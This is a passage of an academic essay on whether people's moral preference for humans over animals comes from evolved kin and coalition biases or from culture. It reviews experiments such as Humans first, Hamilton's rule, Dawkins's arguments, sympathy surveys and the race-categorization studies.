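# Is the preference for humans over animals an evolved group bias or a cultural product, and would it survive reflection?

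## What has to be explained when people put humans first

Most people give humans moral priority over other animals. They eat animals, experiment on them and keep them as property, but the thought of treating a person that way horrifies them. Critics call this attitude speciesism. Richard Ryder coined the word by analogy with racism, and the philosopher Peter Singer took it up in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Psychologists began to study the attitude systematically only in recent years, and its origin is still in dispute. It may extend biases in favor of kin and allies that evolved long before anyone kept livestock, or farming, religion and meat eating may have produced it fairly recently. The answer could bear on whether people would keep the preference if they knew more and reasoned better.

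People can have different reasons for putting a human first. Suppose a woman and a dog each have a broken leg, and there is only one dose of painkiller. Someone might give it to the woman because she has more at stake: she will lie awake worrying about her job, and the dog won't. That person gives equal weight to equal interests but thinks the woman's interest is greater in this case. Someone else might hold that beings who can reason and plan outrank beings who can't, whatever their species. This capacity-based priority would put a very clever chimpanzee above a human with a severe cognitive impairment. Species discounting means giving an interest less weight because the one who has it is not human. Someone who discounts by species would give the woman the painkiller even if the pain, the consequences and the mental capacities were all equal.

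In ordinary life these reasons nearly always favor the same choice, so they are hard to tell apart by watching what people do. Philosophers try to isolate them by stipulation. Shelly Kagan, for instance, holds that a harm to a human is morally worse than an equally severe harm to a dog or a cow. Making the harms equally severe removes the difference in stakes from the comparison. Lloyd, in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, argues that intuition supports Kagan's claim less than one might suppose.

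### The *Humans first* experiments

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six online studies with American participants, 1,919 of whom remained from 2,217 recruits after attention and comprehension checks. In the first study, 250 people read about scientists who had brought together chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans to see how they solved puzzles. Some of these individuals had "lower" capacity, with no self-awareness, planning or grasp of right and wrong, while others had "higher" capacity, with some language, some self-awareness and basic plans for the future. Participants read that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all the individuals could feel pain equally. Two individuals then caught a lethal disease, and there was medicine for only one. Participants judged on a seven-point scale which one it would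 be right to save.

A follow-up described more intelligent chimpanzees, which scientists had enhanced to human level or beyond. Another study replaced the chimpanzees with monkeys or with "Atlans", an invented extraterrestrial species.

| Choice | Human first (%) | Equally right, or flip a coin (%) | Non-human first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee, both lower capacity | 77.2 | 20.4 | 2.4 |
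| Human and chimpanzee, both higher capacity | 78.0 | 18.8 | 3.2 |
| Lower-capacity human, higher-capacity chimpanzee | 66.0 | 20.4 | 13.6 |
| Follow-up: equal capacities, up to above-human level | 70.0 | 26.9 | 3.1 |
| Follow-up: chimpanzee more capable than the human | 53.3 | 17.8 | 28.9 |
| Human and Atlan from a typically advanced species | 55.1 | 36.4 | 8.6 |
| Human and monkey | 85.3 | 8.4 | 6.3 |

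(The follow-up rows average three pairings each. The Atlan and monkey rows average four, in which either side could be the more capable one.)

Most people put the human first when capacities were equal. When the follow-up made the chimpanzee the smarter of the two, 53.3% still chose the human, which was not reliably more than half. However, the average answer leaned toward the human, and fewer than three in ten people chose the chimpanzee.

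Capacity also affected people's choices. In the opening study, 85.6% chose a higher-capacity human over a lower-capacity chimpanzee, and 66.0% still chose the human when the chimpanzee had the higher capacity. But a human's claim to be saved seemed to depend less on intelligence than an animal's did. When choosing between two chimpanzees, 48.0% of participants favored the more capable one. When choosing between two humans, only 32.4% did, and two thirds said that saving either was equally right.

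Several philosophers hold that a cognitively impaired human has full moral status because she belongs to a species whose typical members have advanced minds. Caviola and colleagues used the Atlans to test whether ordinary people think this way. If so, people should give an Atlan more priority relative to a human when the Atlan's species is clever than when it is dull, even if the individual Atlans are equally capable. The researchers found no significant difference.

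These numbers show the direction of the preference but not its size. A person who values a chimpanzee's life at 99% of a human's and a person who gives it no value could both tick "definitely the human". The researchers also don't describe matching the humans and chimpanzees for remaining years of life or for relatives who would grieve, so some participants may have thought the human had more at stake. All the participants were answering online questions about imaginary emergencies. The main analysis excluded the 41 people who rated the chimpanzees as less capable despite the instructions, but the pattern also held when they were included. Many participants would have to have made unstated assumptions about lifespan for those assumptions to explain the 78% figure.

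### Do ordinary people discount by species at all?

Some philosophers deny that people favor humans because of their species. Kagan (2016), in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?*, asks readers to imagine Superman dying of Kryptonite poisoning. Superman isn't human, but hardly anyone thinks his pain matters less for that reason. Kagan concludes that most of us are "modal personists". He defines a person as a self-aware and at least minimally rational being. A modal person is one who could have been a person, such as a human whose brain failed to develop normally before birth. If people give extra weight to persons and modal persons, they will rank an impaired human above a chimpanzee with the same abilities, but not because of species.

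Timmerman (2018), in *You're Probably Not Really a Speciesist*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He imagines Anomaly, a baby born to human parents with a mutation so large that she belongs, genetically, to another species. She looks like any other baby, but her mind will never develop beyond a dog's. He also imagines Irene, a woman with comparable mental capacities whom a mad scientist has made to look like a dog without changing her DNA. Anomaly isn't human if genes define a species, and Irene isn't if bodily form does, yet almost nobody would say that either counts for less. Timmerman infers that people who say "humans matter more than animals" would drop the claim once they saw what it implied, and that they never really believed it.

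Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, answers both by analogy with racism. A white man who treats Black people badly is a racist even if he has never formed a view about moral status, and a white woman who despises Black people is a racist even if she has nothing against Asians. By the same reasoning, someone can be a speciesist without holding any theory, and can be one while discounting pigs but not Superman. As for Anomaly and Irene, Jaquet guesses that people would insist that both are human, even if biologists' definitions implied otherwise. This seems the likelier reaction, but neither philosopher tested his prediction.

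Jaquet reads a little too much into the data on aliens. He cites the Atlan result as refuting Kagan because over half of the participants chose the human. But the figure was 55.1%, which was not statistically distinguishable from half, and in a later study of equally advanced beings, 43.2% said that a human rescuer should flip a coin between a human and an Atlan. Kagan looks roughly right about a very large minority. Jaquet also takes the 85% figure to concern apes with human-like minds, but it comes from the monkey condition, which included pairings of an advanced human with a basic monkey. The stronger evidence against Kagan is that 78.0% favored a higher-capacity human over a higher-capacity chimpanzee. Both had some self-awareness and could make plans and autonomous decisions, which is close to what Kagan means by a person.

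McMahan raises a further difficulty for modal personism in *On 'Modal Personism'*. If it matters what a being could have been, it ought to matter at least as much what it could still become. Suppose a gene therapy could slowly turn a dog into a person. Dogs would then become modal persons, and the view would no longer set humans apart. Jaquet uses a similar case to make a prediction about ordinary people. If such a therapy existed for fish, presumably no one would start giving fish the weight they now give to impaired humans.

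Another way to deny that people discount by species is to say that they use species as a quick stand-in for personhood, the way an airline uses a pilot's age as a stand-in for eyesight. Jaquet replies with a thought experiment about glasses that make persons glow. If species were only a stand-in, people who owned the glasses would look for the glow instead, and would begin treating humans without it as they now treat animals, which nobody expects. The participants in *Humans first* were in a similar position, since they had read explicit descriptions of each individual's mental capacities, and most still chose the human. Perhaps the habit began as a stand-in and then stuck, but that would only explain where it came from, and people who have the habit would still be discounting by species.

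### Two origin stories and three questions

People sort one another into groups, such as ethnicities, nations, religions and parties, and favor their own. This favoritism plausibly helped our ancestors stay safe and cooperate, and the evolutionary explanation is that it extends to species, since animals are the most obvious outsiders. Caviola and colleagues outline this explanation but call it speculative and admit that little evidence bears on it directly. One of their results does fit it. They asked whom a rescuer should feed when humans and equally capable chimpanzees are trapped together. When the rescuer was human, 79% said the humans, and when the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60% said the chimpanzees. Many people, then, seem to see putting humans first as a kind of loyalty, which each species may show to its own. Loyalty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two figures differ.

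On the cultural explanation, people who farm and eat animals, or whose religion sets humans above them, raise children to see that ranking as natural. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, ask whether the ranking is hardwired or acquired, and report that its full-blown form probably emerges only in early adulthood. In a sample of 214, participants who were more religious did not favor humans over aliens any more than others did. This is only weak evidence against the religious part of the explanation, since an unbeliever who grew up in a Christian country may have absorbed the ranking anyway.

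The evolutionary and cultural explanations compete directly only if there is a single thing to explain, and there are at least three: why people favor their own groups at all, why they draw the line at the human species, and why they give animals so much less weight than humans.

Any explanation of why people favor their own groups has to cover football clubs and churches as well as species. The case for an evolved disposition is strongest for this general tendency, but it doesn't follow that people evolved to favor *Homo sapiens* as a whole. Ancestral groups were tiny compared with humanity, and a disposition to stand by one's own band gives no obvious reason to prefer a stranger on another continent to one's own dog. Caviola and colleagues reply that shared humanity stands out whenever the alternative is a non-human. That may be true, but they also cite earlier research in which a significant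 number of people would save their own pet before a foreign tourist.

Participants favored humans over monkeys more than they favored humans over the alien Atlans, even though they rated typical monkeys and typical Atlans as about equally intelligent and equally human-like. If being human were all that mattered, Atlans should do no better than monkeys. The preference therefore seems to be partly a bias against animals, though the researchers treat this result as exploratory. The sharp gap between humans and other species also exists partly because our closest relatives happened to go extinct. The philosopher Horta notes that "human", strictly speaking, covers the whole genus *Homo*, including extinct species such as *Homo erectus*, and suspects that many speciesists would discriminate against those relatives had they survived.

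Then there is the size of the discount. Loyalty to compatriots rarely leads anyone to farm foreigners. In one experiment that Kahane and Caviola describe, 918 people judged whether it was right to kill ten healthy individuals in order to develop a vaccine that would save a hundred of the same species. On a scale where 4 meant neither right nor wrong, the average was 2.85 for humans and 4.85 for pigs. No human's interests competed with the pigs', and the protection against being killed for others' benefit was still far weaker. (The experiment did not match capacities, so some of that gap may reflect beliefs about pigs' minds.)

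A mixed answer is therefore possible. Children everywhere are born ready to learn a language, and the people around them determine which one. Similarly, natural selection might have left humans ready to favor groups, while culture taught them that their species is a group that matters and that animals, as outsiders, matter very little. But Caviola and colleagues suggest that a specific bias against animals could itself have evolved, because animals were predators or prey. That would be an evolutionary explanation of the bias's size. Showing only that group favoritism evolved does not explain why people treat pigs as outsiders, or why they put them so far below humans.

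### Evolved, innate, universal and unchangeable

People arguing about origins often conflate the claims that a trait is evolved, innate, universal and unchangeable. A trait is evolved if natural selection favored it in our ancestors, or favored something else that it came with. "Innate" usually means that the trait develops in an individual without learning. A trait is universal if everybody has it, and unchangeable if nothing we could do would alter it.

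None of these implies the others. The ability to digest milk in adulthood evolved, but many adults lack it. Many songbirds sing a song typical of their species, but a young bird that never hears an adult won't get it right. Everyone knows that fire burns, but only because they learned it. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that damages the brain, yet a special diet from infancy largely prevents the damage. Plenty of people never lose an accent they picked up entirely from their neighbors.

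"Innate" is the worst of the four words. In *Innateness and the sciences*, Mameli and Bateson (2006) consider many possible meanings, including being typical of a species, being an adaptation, and reliably appearing at a particular stage of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*, philosophers agree almost universally that the everyday notion does not fit with biology.

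Whether the preference for humans is universal, whether it evolved and whether it can change are separate questions. If every society ranked humans above animals, that would not show that the ranking evolved, because nearly every society has also lived by using animals and could have learned the ranking from that. Children favor humans much less than adults do, but the preference could still have evolved, since some evolved traits, such as beards, appear only after childhood. Solid proof that it evolved would still leave open how far argument, experience or a change of diet could shift it.

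Whether people would give up their preference for humans on reflection depends on what they would value after correcting their ignorance, errors of reasoning and inconsistencies. Philosophers call working this out idealization. They have proposed several methods for it, which could lead to different conclusions about animals.

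## The kinship explanation, from Hamilton's rule to Petrinovich's rescue dilemmas

Most people look after their relatives before anyone else, and biologists can explain why. The same explanation can't be applied to the preference for humans over animals just by calling humanity one very large family, because that misunderstands what relatedness is. A more careful version, in which feelings that evolved for relatives also extend to anything humanlike, is harder to dismiss.

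### Hamilton's rule

A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread even when helping is costly, because relatives are likelier than average to carry the same gene. Biologists call this kin selection. In the 1960s W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favors helping:

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper, both in expected offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Birch and Okasha (2015) illustrate this with a remark attributed to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Those numbers are the break-even points, since *r* is 1/2 for a full brother and 1/8 for a first cousin.

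It would be natural to read *r* as the share of DNA that two individuals have in common, but that isn't what it means. It measures how much more alike they are than average:

*r* = (*Q* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

*Q* is the genetic similarity of the two individuals, and *q* is the average similarity between members of the population. Suppose that any two members match at 99% of their genes. Full siblings inherit the same parental copies of half their genes, and they match at the usual 99% of the other half. Their similarity is therefore 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.99) = 0.995, and *r* = 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5. If the population average were 20%, siblings would have a similarity of 0.6, and *r* would still be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, because the similarity that everyone shares cancels out.

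This is how the rule works for an act that costs the helper 1 and gives the recipient 3, when the average similarity is 0.99:

| Recipient | *Q* | *r* | *r* × *b* | Does selection favor helping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 0.995 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| First cousin | 0.99125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | No |
| Random conspecific | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Someone slightly less similar than average | 0.989 | −0.1 | −0.3 | No |

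The cousin would qualify if the benefit rose above 8. But no benefit is big enough for the random conspecific (member of the same species), because its relatedness is zero, and zero times any benefit is zero. Kin selection does not favor any sacrifice for a stranger, even one of the animal's own species.

### Why shared DNA doesn't make a species a family

In 1978 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn objected that this way of counting was misleading. He cited an estimate that humans and chimpanzees share 99% of their genetic material, and another that human races are fifty times closer to one another than humans are to chimpanzees. Supposedly unrelated people therefore share more than 99% of their genes. If a gene spreads by making its bearers help other bearers, and people have nearly all the same genes, why wouldn't natural selection favor kindness to every human?

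The biologist Richard Dawkins (1979) replied in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection* with an argument that needs almost no mathematics. He imagines a population that consists almost entirely of universal altruists, who help any member of the species at some disadvantage to themselves. A few mutants are kin altruists, who help only close relatives. If one animal in a hundred is a kin altruist, a universal altruist's help reaches a kin altruist about 1% of the time, which is no better than chance. But a kin altruist helps her siblings, and about half of them have also inherited the gene for kin altruism. Kin altruists therefore get their full share of the universal altruists' help, plus extra help from one another, and their gene spreads until universal altruism has disappeared. Universal altruism can't return in the same way, because a rare universal altruist among kin altruists gives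 nearly all her help to bearers of the rival gene and gets very little in return.

Some lizards are an even clearer example. They belong to all-female races that reproduce without mating, and every lizard in a race appears to be a genetic copy of a single founder. Dawkins doesn't expect these lizards to make heroic sacrifices for one another, though someone who counted shared genes would. The founder came from an ordinary sexual population and had no special genes for helping her whole race. If one of her descendants acquired such a gene by mutation, she would put herself at a disadvantage by helping lizards with and without the mutation equally, so her line would shrink.

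Species discounting is also hard to explain by shared DNA. If a 99% match were a reason for loyalty, people should be almost as loyal to chimpanzees as to one another, but the participants in *Humans first* clearly weren't.

If anything, conspecifics have more reason to be rivals than friends. They eat the same food, look for the same shelter and compete for the same mates. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976) Dawkins gives the example of a mole and a blackbird. They may compete for worms, but two blackbirds compete for worms and for everything else. The same goes for people. To an ancestral herder, an unrelated man in the next camp was a possible thief and a rival for grazing, while a cow gave milk. If the herder could save only one of them, and cared only about his own reproductive success and his relatives', he might well have done better to save the cow. (He might also have wanted the man as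 an ally, but that is a different explanation, and it has nothing to do with kinship.)

Hamilton did describe conditions in which people who aren't close family could evolve to treat one another almost like siblings. He imagined a species living in small, partly isolated towns, with only one migrant moving between towns every two generations. Inbreeding would then raise the average relatedness of two people in the same town to about that of full siblings. He expected altruism within towns and strong xenophobia between them. Dawkins adds that neighbors would seem generous to one another compared with how they treated foreigners, but selfish compared with how they treated their actual siblings, because neighbors compete for the same resources. If ancestral humans lived in something like Hamilton's towns, kin selection might have made them loyal to their band. But it would also have made them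 hostile to most of humanity, which is nearly the opposite of the general preference for humans that needs explaining.

Group selection, the differential survival of whole groups, wouldn't explain loyalty to *Homo sapiens*. The the idea would be that species whose members stood by one another outlasted the rest. In *The Selfish Gene* Dawkins points out that a selfish individual in a loyal species would take help without giving any, and would leave more descendants than its loyal neighbors. He also asks why anyone who believes in selection for the good of the species should stop at species. By the same reasoning, he suggests, perhaps lions should spare antelopes, their fellow mammals, and eat birds instead. Biologists have since revived some forms of group selection, but mostly to explain cooperation inside groups such as tribes or colonies, so these might explain loyalty to a tribe but not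 to a whole species.

Dawkins applied this reasoning to speciesism. He observed that the law protects a human fetus far better than an adult chimpanzee, although the chimpanzee can feel and think. He said he didn't know whether anyone could defend this logically, but that it had "no proper basis in evolutionary biology". He is right that natural selection is very unlikely to have favored loyalty to the species as such, but that doesn't settle where the attitude came from. A taste for sweets has no useful function where sweets are plentiful, yet it is still an evolved taste. Species discounting could likewise be a by-product of feelings that benefited our ancestors, even if the discounting itself did not.

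### Feelings that misfire

Animals follow rough rules rather than calculating *r*, and these rules spread because they led the animals' ancestors to help relatives often enough. Dawkins suggests that a parent bird might follow a rule like "feed anything that squawks inside your nest". This works well until a cuckoo lays an egg there. The bird then wears itself out feeding a chick of another species because of a rule that kin selection produced.

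A rule for helping kin might misfire in people too, but how it misfires depends on the rule. Dawkins mentions the rule "care for any individual you often see", which would favor relatives wherever families stay together. Someone who followed it would get attached to whoever lived in the house, including the dog, and feel little for a stranger overseas. That fits the people who would save their own pet before a foreign tourist, but not the large majority who put an unknown human before an unknown chimpanzee.

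Kinship can explain a preference for humans in general only if the evolved rule responds to resemblance. Relatives tend to look, sound and smell alike, so an ancestor who felt warmly toward those who resembled her would often have felt warmly toward her kin. Perhaps that warmth now extends to anyone with a human face and an upright body, and fades as bodies become less like ours. This would explain why hardly anyone minds that Superman, who looks human, comes from another planet, and why people feel more for an ape than for a crab.

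The formula for relatedness creates a problem for this explanation, because a mechanism for picking out kin has to ignore what everybody has in common. If our ancestors had felt kinship toward anyone with a human face, they would have felt it toward everyone they met, including rivals, and the feeling would not have helped them tell relatives from non-relatives. Selection should instead have tuned a kin detector to the small differences between human faces. A defender could reply that ancestral people seldom met anyone outside their own band, so nearly every humanlike creature they met was some sort of relative and a crude rule was good enough. That may be so, but the reply only works if people competed mainly with other bands, since otherwise the relatives they helped were also their main rivals.

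The by-product explanation is more plausible if it starts from social feeling in general. People need to read one another's moods, comfort children and notice when a companion is in pain. They rely partly on faces, eyes, voices and gestures, and those of some animals are rather like ours. On this version, social feeling extends to animals and mostly works in their favor. It explains why people feel anything for a chimpanzee, and they discount a fish because it prompts very little of this feeling. Kinship would then be only part of the explanation, since people also read the moods of friends and enemies.

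### Sympathy and evolutionary distance

The best direct test of this idea is an online survey by Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), reported in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*. Divergence time is how long ago two species last had a common ancestor. The researchers used 6.7 million years for humans and chimpanzees, and about 1.5 billion years for humans and plants.

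They chose 52 species: 47 animals, including humans, plus four plants and a fungus. They used four photographs of each species, each showing a different adult. The researchers left out young animals, because juvenile features attract sympathy, and domestic animals, because people have bred them partly for their appeal. Where they could, they also avoided species made famous by the media, for example by showing a beluga whale instead of a bottlenose dolphin.

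Each participant saw 22 random pairs of photographs, with no information about the species, and answered the same question about each pair. To measure empathy, some said which of the two they felt better able to understand emotionally. To measure compassion, the others said which they would spare first if both were in danger of death. Miralles and colleagues kept 2,347 of the 3,509 participants. They excluded minors, people with incomplete data and people who contradicted themselves when pairs were repeated, and they kept only European nationals to limit cultural variation.

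A species' score was the proportion of its pairings in which participants chose it. Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 and compassion scores from 0.08 to 0.79. Both fell as divergence time rose, then leveled off at around 600 million years. Participants also chose faster when one species was much more distant from us than the other. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87, but participants were much less willing to spare a tick, and much more willing to spare an oak, than the empathy scores would suggest. The great white shark's compassion score was also surprisingly high.

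Miralles and colleagues explain the pattern by anthropomorphic stimuli, outward features that people intuitively recognize as like their own. The more of these an animal has, the more it engages the mental processes people normally use with one another. They liken this to the occasional adoptions across species among birds and mammals, such as the wild capuchin monkeys that raised a marmoset. They also suggest that sympathy for animals may itself have been useful, since a hunter who could read an animal's mood could better predict what it would do.

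People can see bodies but not divergence times, and bodies are only a rough guide to ancestry. The coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, is more closely related to us than to a trout, but most people would group it with the trout. So even on the researchers' own explanation, resemblance causes the preference, and relatedness matters only because relatives tend to look alike.

One alternative explanation to resemblance is perceived mind. A chimpanzee has a richer emotional life than a scallop, and the empathy question was about whose emotions participants could understand, so someone with no bias toward humanlike bodies could have given similar answers. This is less of a problem for the compassion question, but people who think a scallop feels nothing still have a good reason to spare the chimpanzee. The survey can't separate the two explanations because it didn't vary the animals' looks while holding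 their minds constant.

Familiarity is another. Leaving out pets and dolphins helped, but Europeans who have never met a gorilla still grew up seeing gorillas in picture books. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, gives shared signals such as faces and voices a large role, but also notes that children's stories, pets and the media concentrate on mammals. He adds that people often feel more compassion for octopuses or bees once they learn how clever or cooperative they are, which would suggest that the gradient isn't a fixed response to body shape.

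Domestic animals would be an especially useful test of the theory, but the survey excluded them. Ragusa offers dogs, cats and horses as examples of animals that are close to us in evolution, and they are closer than lizards. But rats are more closely related to us than any of the three, and people don't generally love rats more than dogs. Dogs and pigs are equally distant from us, because their lineages separated from ours at the same time. Yet *Perceptions of Human-Animal Relationships and Their Impacts on Animal Ethics* (Pelé, Georges and colleagues, 2021) points out that Europeans eat pork and not dog meat, even though the two species are similar in size, lifespan and intelligence. Paruzel Czachura (2024) studied 412 Polish children and adults and found a result that fits the theory even less well. Both age groups prioritized humans over chimpanzees more strongly than over dogs, although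 chimpanzees are our closest living relatives and look much more like us. Living with dogs, or hearing stories about them, seems to outweigh both kinship and resemblance.

In their survey, Miralles and colleagues found no sudden break between humans and other species, and they contrast this smooth slope with the sharp line that many religions and ethical theories draw around humanity. But their scores could hardly have measured a gap between humans and apes. A species' score is based on how often it won against all kinds of opponents, and only a few pairings set a human against an ape. If everybody had always spared the human, a chimpanzee could still have scored about 0.98 by beating everything else.

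Participants were surprisingly willing to spare another organism over a human. None of the 52 species, humans included, scored above 0.79 on compassion, so people chose the other organism in at least a fifth of the pairings that included a human. In *Humans first*, by contrast, the great majority put a human before even a monkey, one of our closer relatives. Perhaps people who volunteer for a survey about other species care about wildlife more than most, or some of them treated the question as a game. Either way, the survey is better evidence about how people rank animals than about why they put humans first. Its authors also say that researchers would need to repeat it with other groups, such as hunter-gatherers or herders, before anyone could generalize to all humans.

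Other findings suggest that a gradual decline in sympathy can't be the whole explanation. Monkeys fared worse against humans than the Atlans did, though participants thought monkeys and Atlans were about equally human-like. In ten studies with 4,662 participants, Caviola (2020) found that people were more willing to harm animals than humans for others' benefit, even when they felt more socially connected to the animals. If people favored humans because they felt more connected to them, feeling more connected to the animals should have reversed the preference, or at least removed it. So resemblance probably explains a fair amount of the ranking among wild animals, but much less of the gap between humans and all of them.

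### Petrinovich's dilemmas

Long before these studies, the psychologist Lewis Petrinovich tried to show that evolution shaped people's moral intuitions, including this one. In *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993) gave university students dilemmas in which some individuals would live and others would die. They varied who those individuals were to find out which features most affected the students' answers.

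Three features affected the students' choices most. One was species, which the researchers called "Speciesism". Another was "Inclusive Fitness", a person's interest, in Hamilton's sense, in their own survival and that of their relatives. The third was whether the potential victims held an abhorrent political philosophy, Nazism. Social contract considerations and the number of lives at stake mattered somewhat less. Whether the student had to act or merely let something happen had only a weak effect, as did membership of an elite or of an endangered species.

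Five years later, *A preliminary cross-cultural study of moral intuitions* (O'Neill, 1998) extended this research to students at National Taiwan University who spoke Chinese as their native language. Over half belonged to an Eastern religion. Their answers resembled those of several American samples, and the same features mattered to them. Earlier work had also found that these features were unrelated to gender or ethnicity. O'Neill takes these findings to support an evolved human nature, made up of tendencies that would have increased inclusive fitness and encouraged people to trade favors in the environment where humans evolved.

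The Taiwanese result counts against the idea that people put humans first only because the Bible gave them dominion over the animals, since students from a largely non-Christian background answered like Americans. But two groups of university students are a narrow basis for a claim about human nature, and both groups grew up in societies that raise animals for food.

The ranking of features doesn't show what Petrinovich needed either, as the aversion to Nazis shows most clearly. The Nazi party dates from 1920, so no one evolved a specific aversion to its members. Everyone who has the aversion learned it from parents, teachers, books or films. Yet it influenced the students' choices about as much as anything did. So people can give a feature great weight in life-and-death decisions, and find its importance obvious, even though they learned to care about it. It is plausible that people evolved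 to shun dangerous enemies and learned from history that Nazis are dangerous, but then the preference for humans may also be partly evolved and partly learned.

These studies also treated species and inclusive fitness as separate features. Hamilton's rule predicts that a student will save her brother and let a stranger die, but it doesn't explain why she would save a stranger and let a dog die, because neither is her close relative. Reciprocity doesn't explain much either, since a stranger she will never meet again can't repay her. Saving the stranger shows that she prefers humans, but she would make the same choice if she had learned that preference as a child.

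A better test would look for patterns that inclusive fitness predicts and the alternatives don't. In choices between people, for example, willingness to help should drop by steps from siblings to cousins to strangers, and it should be weaker for relatives who are too old to have more children. Those results would be good evidence about family loyalty, but a comparable test for species is much harder to devise. Kin selection already gives no reason to help a human stranger, so it can't predict that people would help an animal even less. The by-product explanation is easier to test because it implies that changing how humanlike an animal looks should change how people treat it even if its mind stays the same, though the 1993 dilemmas weren't designed to test this.

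The numbers from such studies also depend on wording. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas with identical outcomes, but described the choice to half of them as killing and to the other half as saving. The wording strongly affected the answers. The preference for humans still turns up under many wordings and in many later experiments, so this effect doesn't make it an illusion, but one shouldn't read much into exactly how strong it looks in any one questionnaire.

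In *Darwinian Dominion* (1999), the last book of a trilogy, Petrinovich builds a moral case on this foundation. He accepts that other animals can think and suffer and have needs, but argues that human interests should prevail over comparable animal ones because humans have a unique set of cognitive abilities, which develop out of emotional attachments. Even if he is right about how people's attachments develop, it is a separate question whether such facts could justify his conclusion.

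Even on the facts, the two halves of his reason don't fit the preference very well. A preference based on cognitive abilities would be capacity-based priority, which only a minority of participants in *Humans first* accepted when it favored the chimpanzee. As for attachments, people form them with particular individuals, such as a daughter, a husband or an old friend, and not with billions of strangers. Many people are also deeply attached to a dog.

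## The coalition explanation and the experiments on categorizing people by race

Unrelated people can gain a great deal by supporting one another, so natural selection could have favored loyalty to allies even though it gave nobody a reason to be loyal to a whole species. A herder who saved his cow and let a man from the next camp die, for example, might have lost a future ally. Perhaps people now treat all humans as allies and animals as outsiders. Psychologists have tested the best-known version of this idea on race and found that people categorize one another by race less when race no longer shows who is allied with whom, but this finding is harder to apply to animals than it looks.

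### What coalitions are for

In *Groups in Mind* (2010), Tooby and Cosmides define a coalition as a set of individuals who act together toward a shared goal and divide what they gain. Two people can usually beat one, so someone with reliable friends wins disputes that he would lose alone. Tooby and Cosmides argue that such conflicts, from quarrels inside a band to wars between bands, mattered so much to our ancestors' survival and reproduction that people evolved a coalitional psychology, a set of mental mechanisms specialized for dealing with them.

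Allies are useful, yet few animal species form coalitions beyond close kin. Tooby and Cosmides think the biggest obstacles are free-riding and coordination. If a band drives its neighbors off a good hunting ground, a man who stayed home can hunt there too without having risked his life. A coalition therefore needs members who notice and resent shirkers, and Tooby and Cosmides think humans evolved to do both. Coordination is even harder, because nobody wants to be the only one who turns up for a raid. Each man has to know that the others are coming, that they know he is coming, and so on without end. In Tooby and Cosmides's account, people get around this regress partly because human minds work alike. When several people witness the same outrage, each feels angry, sees the anger on the others' faces, and can act on the assumption that the others will too.

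People also need to know who is allied with whom. Sharing food and living together are signs of alliance, while avoidance, disgust and refusing to help are signs of enmity. People use these signs to infer other alliances and enmities, for instance that a friend's enemy is probably an enemy. But nobody can watch everybody, so it helps to learn which noticeable features, such as an accent or a style of dress, go with which side.

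Tooby and Cosmides use the term "welfare trade-off ratio" for the weight that someone gives another person's welfare compared with her own. A woman with a ratio of 0.5 toward a friend would give up $10 to get him $25, since half of 25 is more than 10, but not to get him $15. Allies have high ratios toward each other, and enemies can have negative ones. Species discounting might then be a low ratio that people have toward all animals because they don't see animals as allies.

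### How memory errors reveal categories

It would be odd if people had evolved to notice race, because our ancestors traveled on foot and rarely moved more than 40 miles, so they almost never met anyone from a population distant enough to count as another race. Yet decades of studies had found that people automatically register the race, sex and age of everyone they meet, and nobody had found a situation in which they stopped registering race. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, proposed that people notice race only because, in societies that are not fully integrated, it helps them predict who sides with whom.

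The researchers told students that they would see members of two basketball teams that had been in a fight the previous season. Each team had two Black and two white players, all young men. The students then saw photographs of the eight players, one at a time, each with an angry sentence the player had supposedly said. They saw 24 sentences, for 8.5 seconds each. After a one-minute distraction, the students took an unannounced test in which they saw all eight photographs and had to match each sentence to its speaker.

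The task is difficult, and the researchers studied the mistakes. A student who thinks of the speakers as Black and white will tend to mix up players of the same race, while one who thinks of them as teams will tend to mix up teammates.

For any sentence, only one wrong answer matches the speaker in both team and race, while two wrong answers fit each of the other descriptions. The researchers therefore halved the other counts before comparing them. Here is how that works for an invented student who made 14 mistakes:

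| Player wrongly chosen | Mistakes | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| Same team, same race | 4 | 4 |
| Same team, different race | 2 | 1 |
| Other team, same race | 6 | 3 |
| Other team, different race | 2 | 1 |

Her score for race is (4 + 3) − (1 + 1) = 5, and her score for team is (4 + 1) − (3 + 1) = 1. She was sorting the men mostly by race. Someone who guessed at random would score about zero on both.

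In one experiment all the men wore shirts of the same color, so the students could work out the teams only from what the men said. In another, one team wore gray and the other yellow. Earlier research had shown that people don't sort others by shirt color when it has no social meaning. The researchers also ran both versions with men and women on each team instead of Black and white men. The effect size *r* in the table runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean stronger sorting.

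| Players on each team | Shirts | Sorting by team (*r*) | Sorting by race or sex (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white men | All alike | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Black and white men | Team colors | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Men and women | All alike | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Men and women | Team colors | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Team colors made students sort people much more by team and less by race. When Kurzban and colleagues repeated the race experiments with photographs of different men, sorting by race dropped from 0.57 to 0.15, which was not reliably different from zero. The change seemed to take less than four minutes, despite the students' lifetime of experience with race.

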